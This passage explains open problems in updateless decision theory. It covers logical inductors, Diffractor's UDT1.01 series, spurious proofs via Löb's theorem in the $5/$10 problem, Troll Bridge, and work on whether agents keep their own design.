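To weigh effects on other branches, *Essential Miscellanea* has the agent use the beliefs of its latest self that didn't yet know the outcome. An agent that calculated the digit on Tuesday would use its beliefs from Monday night, including everything it had learned about Omega by then. A later self would see no point in paying, and a much earlier one would have preferred to wait for more information before committing. The agent can't consult a self from the other branch, because there is no fact about what it would believe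 if pi were different. The agent may break the earlier self's commitment if the ordinary consequences of keeping it turn out to be far worse than that self expected.

Logical inductors don't fit this scheme as they stand. The price of one statement can depend on the prices of all the others, so an agent can't work out an early inductor's price for a single new statement without working out its entire state. Diffractor fixes this by imagining a hotel with infinitely many floors, where each statement has a room on the floor that matches its length. Traders carry money upwards and bet as they go, but when they bet on a statement, they can only use prices from the same floor or lower, and from the same day or earlier. Each price then depends on finitely many others, so an agent can later work out the early inductor's price for any statement.

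One drawback of the restriction is that when a long calculation reveals that the future looks better than the agent thought, the agent can't always correct its present estimate, which is at a lower level. Another is that traders that spread their money over ever longer statements have little left for any one of them, or have to wait a very long time to get it back. Diffractor concludes that the agent's early beliefs about extremely long statements will be worthless, and that the agent needs some way to ignore them.

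### Assumptions that make the problem smaller

Even with good probabilities, an agent has too many policies to compare. In the model of *UDT1.01: The Story So Far*, an agent with two possible observations and two actions at each of ten steps can face 1,023 situations, so it has 2¹⁰²³ policies, a number with 308 digits. The environment might respond differently to each one. No learning method can succeed in every such environment, since an environment might reward a single policy and punish all the others.

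Diffractor therefore assumes that the effects of small changes in behaviour add up. The agent then needs to know only how a small change in one situation affects what happens in each of the others, which takes roughly two million numbers in this example. If it tracks only the effects on its expected utility, it needs roughly two thousand. But it settles for a policy that no small change would improve and, unlike UDT 1.1, does not coordinate its answers across branches.

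The method also needs to limit how much later decisions can influence the agent's earlier expectations. Without such a limit, the early self might believe that almost every later choice matters greatly to some other branch, and permanently bind the agent to bad decisions. Logical inductors don't provide this limit, because traders who bet only fractions of a cent can still push a price to an extreme. Diffractor suggests making traders bid for influence in an auction, where a false claim would tie up a significant amount of money, but hasn't worked out the details.

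Diffractor planned ten posts in the series and promised the main result, an algorithm, in the eighth, but the index listed only five at the end of 2025. The fifth reports progress on early beliefs but does not yet give a way to put an inductor into the decision procedure. Soto is more pessimistic after working on the subject with Demski. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), he thinks it unlikely that a fully satisfactory version of updatelessness exists, or that very intelligent systems would adopt one automatically.

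### Actions the agent can prove it won't take

False assumptions cause trouble even when the agent knows every relevant digit and nobody is predicting its choice. To choose between two actions, an agent has to consider what would happen if it took each, but it will take only one. If it can prove which one, then the assumption that it takes the other is provably false, like the assumption that the 10,000th digit of pi is odd.

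A standard example has an agent choose between $5 and $10. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 would bring more money than taking the $10. It takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 if it doesn't. Now consider this statement:

If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0.

Suppose the agent found a proof of the statement. It would then take the $5, which makes the first half true. The second half would also be true, because in formal logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove this implication can also prove the statement itself. With enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

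The proof is valid, but the agent goes wrong by treating a logical "if" as a guide to what would happen if it acted differently. The 2013 workshop notes call such proofs "spurious" and observe that they work by first establishing what the agent does. Natural proofs about an action's consequences don't need that step, which is one reason the notes give shorter proofs more weight.

Another remedy is to have the agent try each action occasionally and learn from the results. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows how this fails when a predictor rewards the agent for being likely to take the $5. Suppose the reward is $100 and the agent nearly always takes the $5, for a total of $105. When it occasionally takes the $10, the forecast hasn't changed, so it gets $110. It learns to prefer the $10 and eventually takes it nearly every time, and by then the predictor has stopped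 paying the reward.

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* suggests that there may be no single correct procedure for reasoning about such cases. Many different opinions about what would happen could be rational, as long as they follow a few consistency rules, as probabilities do. Its test case is Troll Bridge, in which a troll blows up a bridge if an inconsistency in an agent's own logic leads the agent to cross. An argument like the one about the $5 persuades the agent that crossing would end in disaster, so it doesn't cross. The argument assumes that an agent that had proved this wouldn't cross. On the subjective view it still might, because its estimate of what would happen if it crossed doesn't have to follow the proof. This blocks the bad argument, but doesn't by itself determine what an agent should believe would have happened if the digit had been odd.

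Löb's theorem had also obstructed work on whether agents would keep their own design, because early models required an agent to prove that its successor's actions would meet certain criteria. *Understanding Trust* (Demski and two co-authors, 2025) builds on Armstrong's observation that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. It sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would preserve their properties, for several versions of updateless decision theory. Such results could help show that an agent wouldn't abandon its early probabilities for mathematical claims as it learned more, although someone would still have to choose those probabilities.

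Demski had said in an earlier discussion that he expected such results to need the strong assumption that an agent's decision to bind its later self is connected with the rest of the world in the same way as the later self's own decision would be. One critic doubted that this is usually true. A person who programs an AI to act in a certain way probably decides much as other people do, but if the AI chose for itself a thousand years later, with vastly more computing power, it might decide more like other superintelligences.
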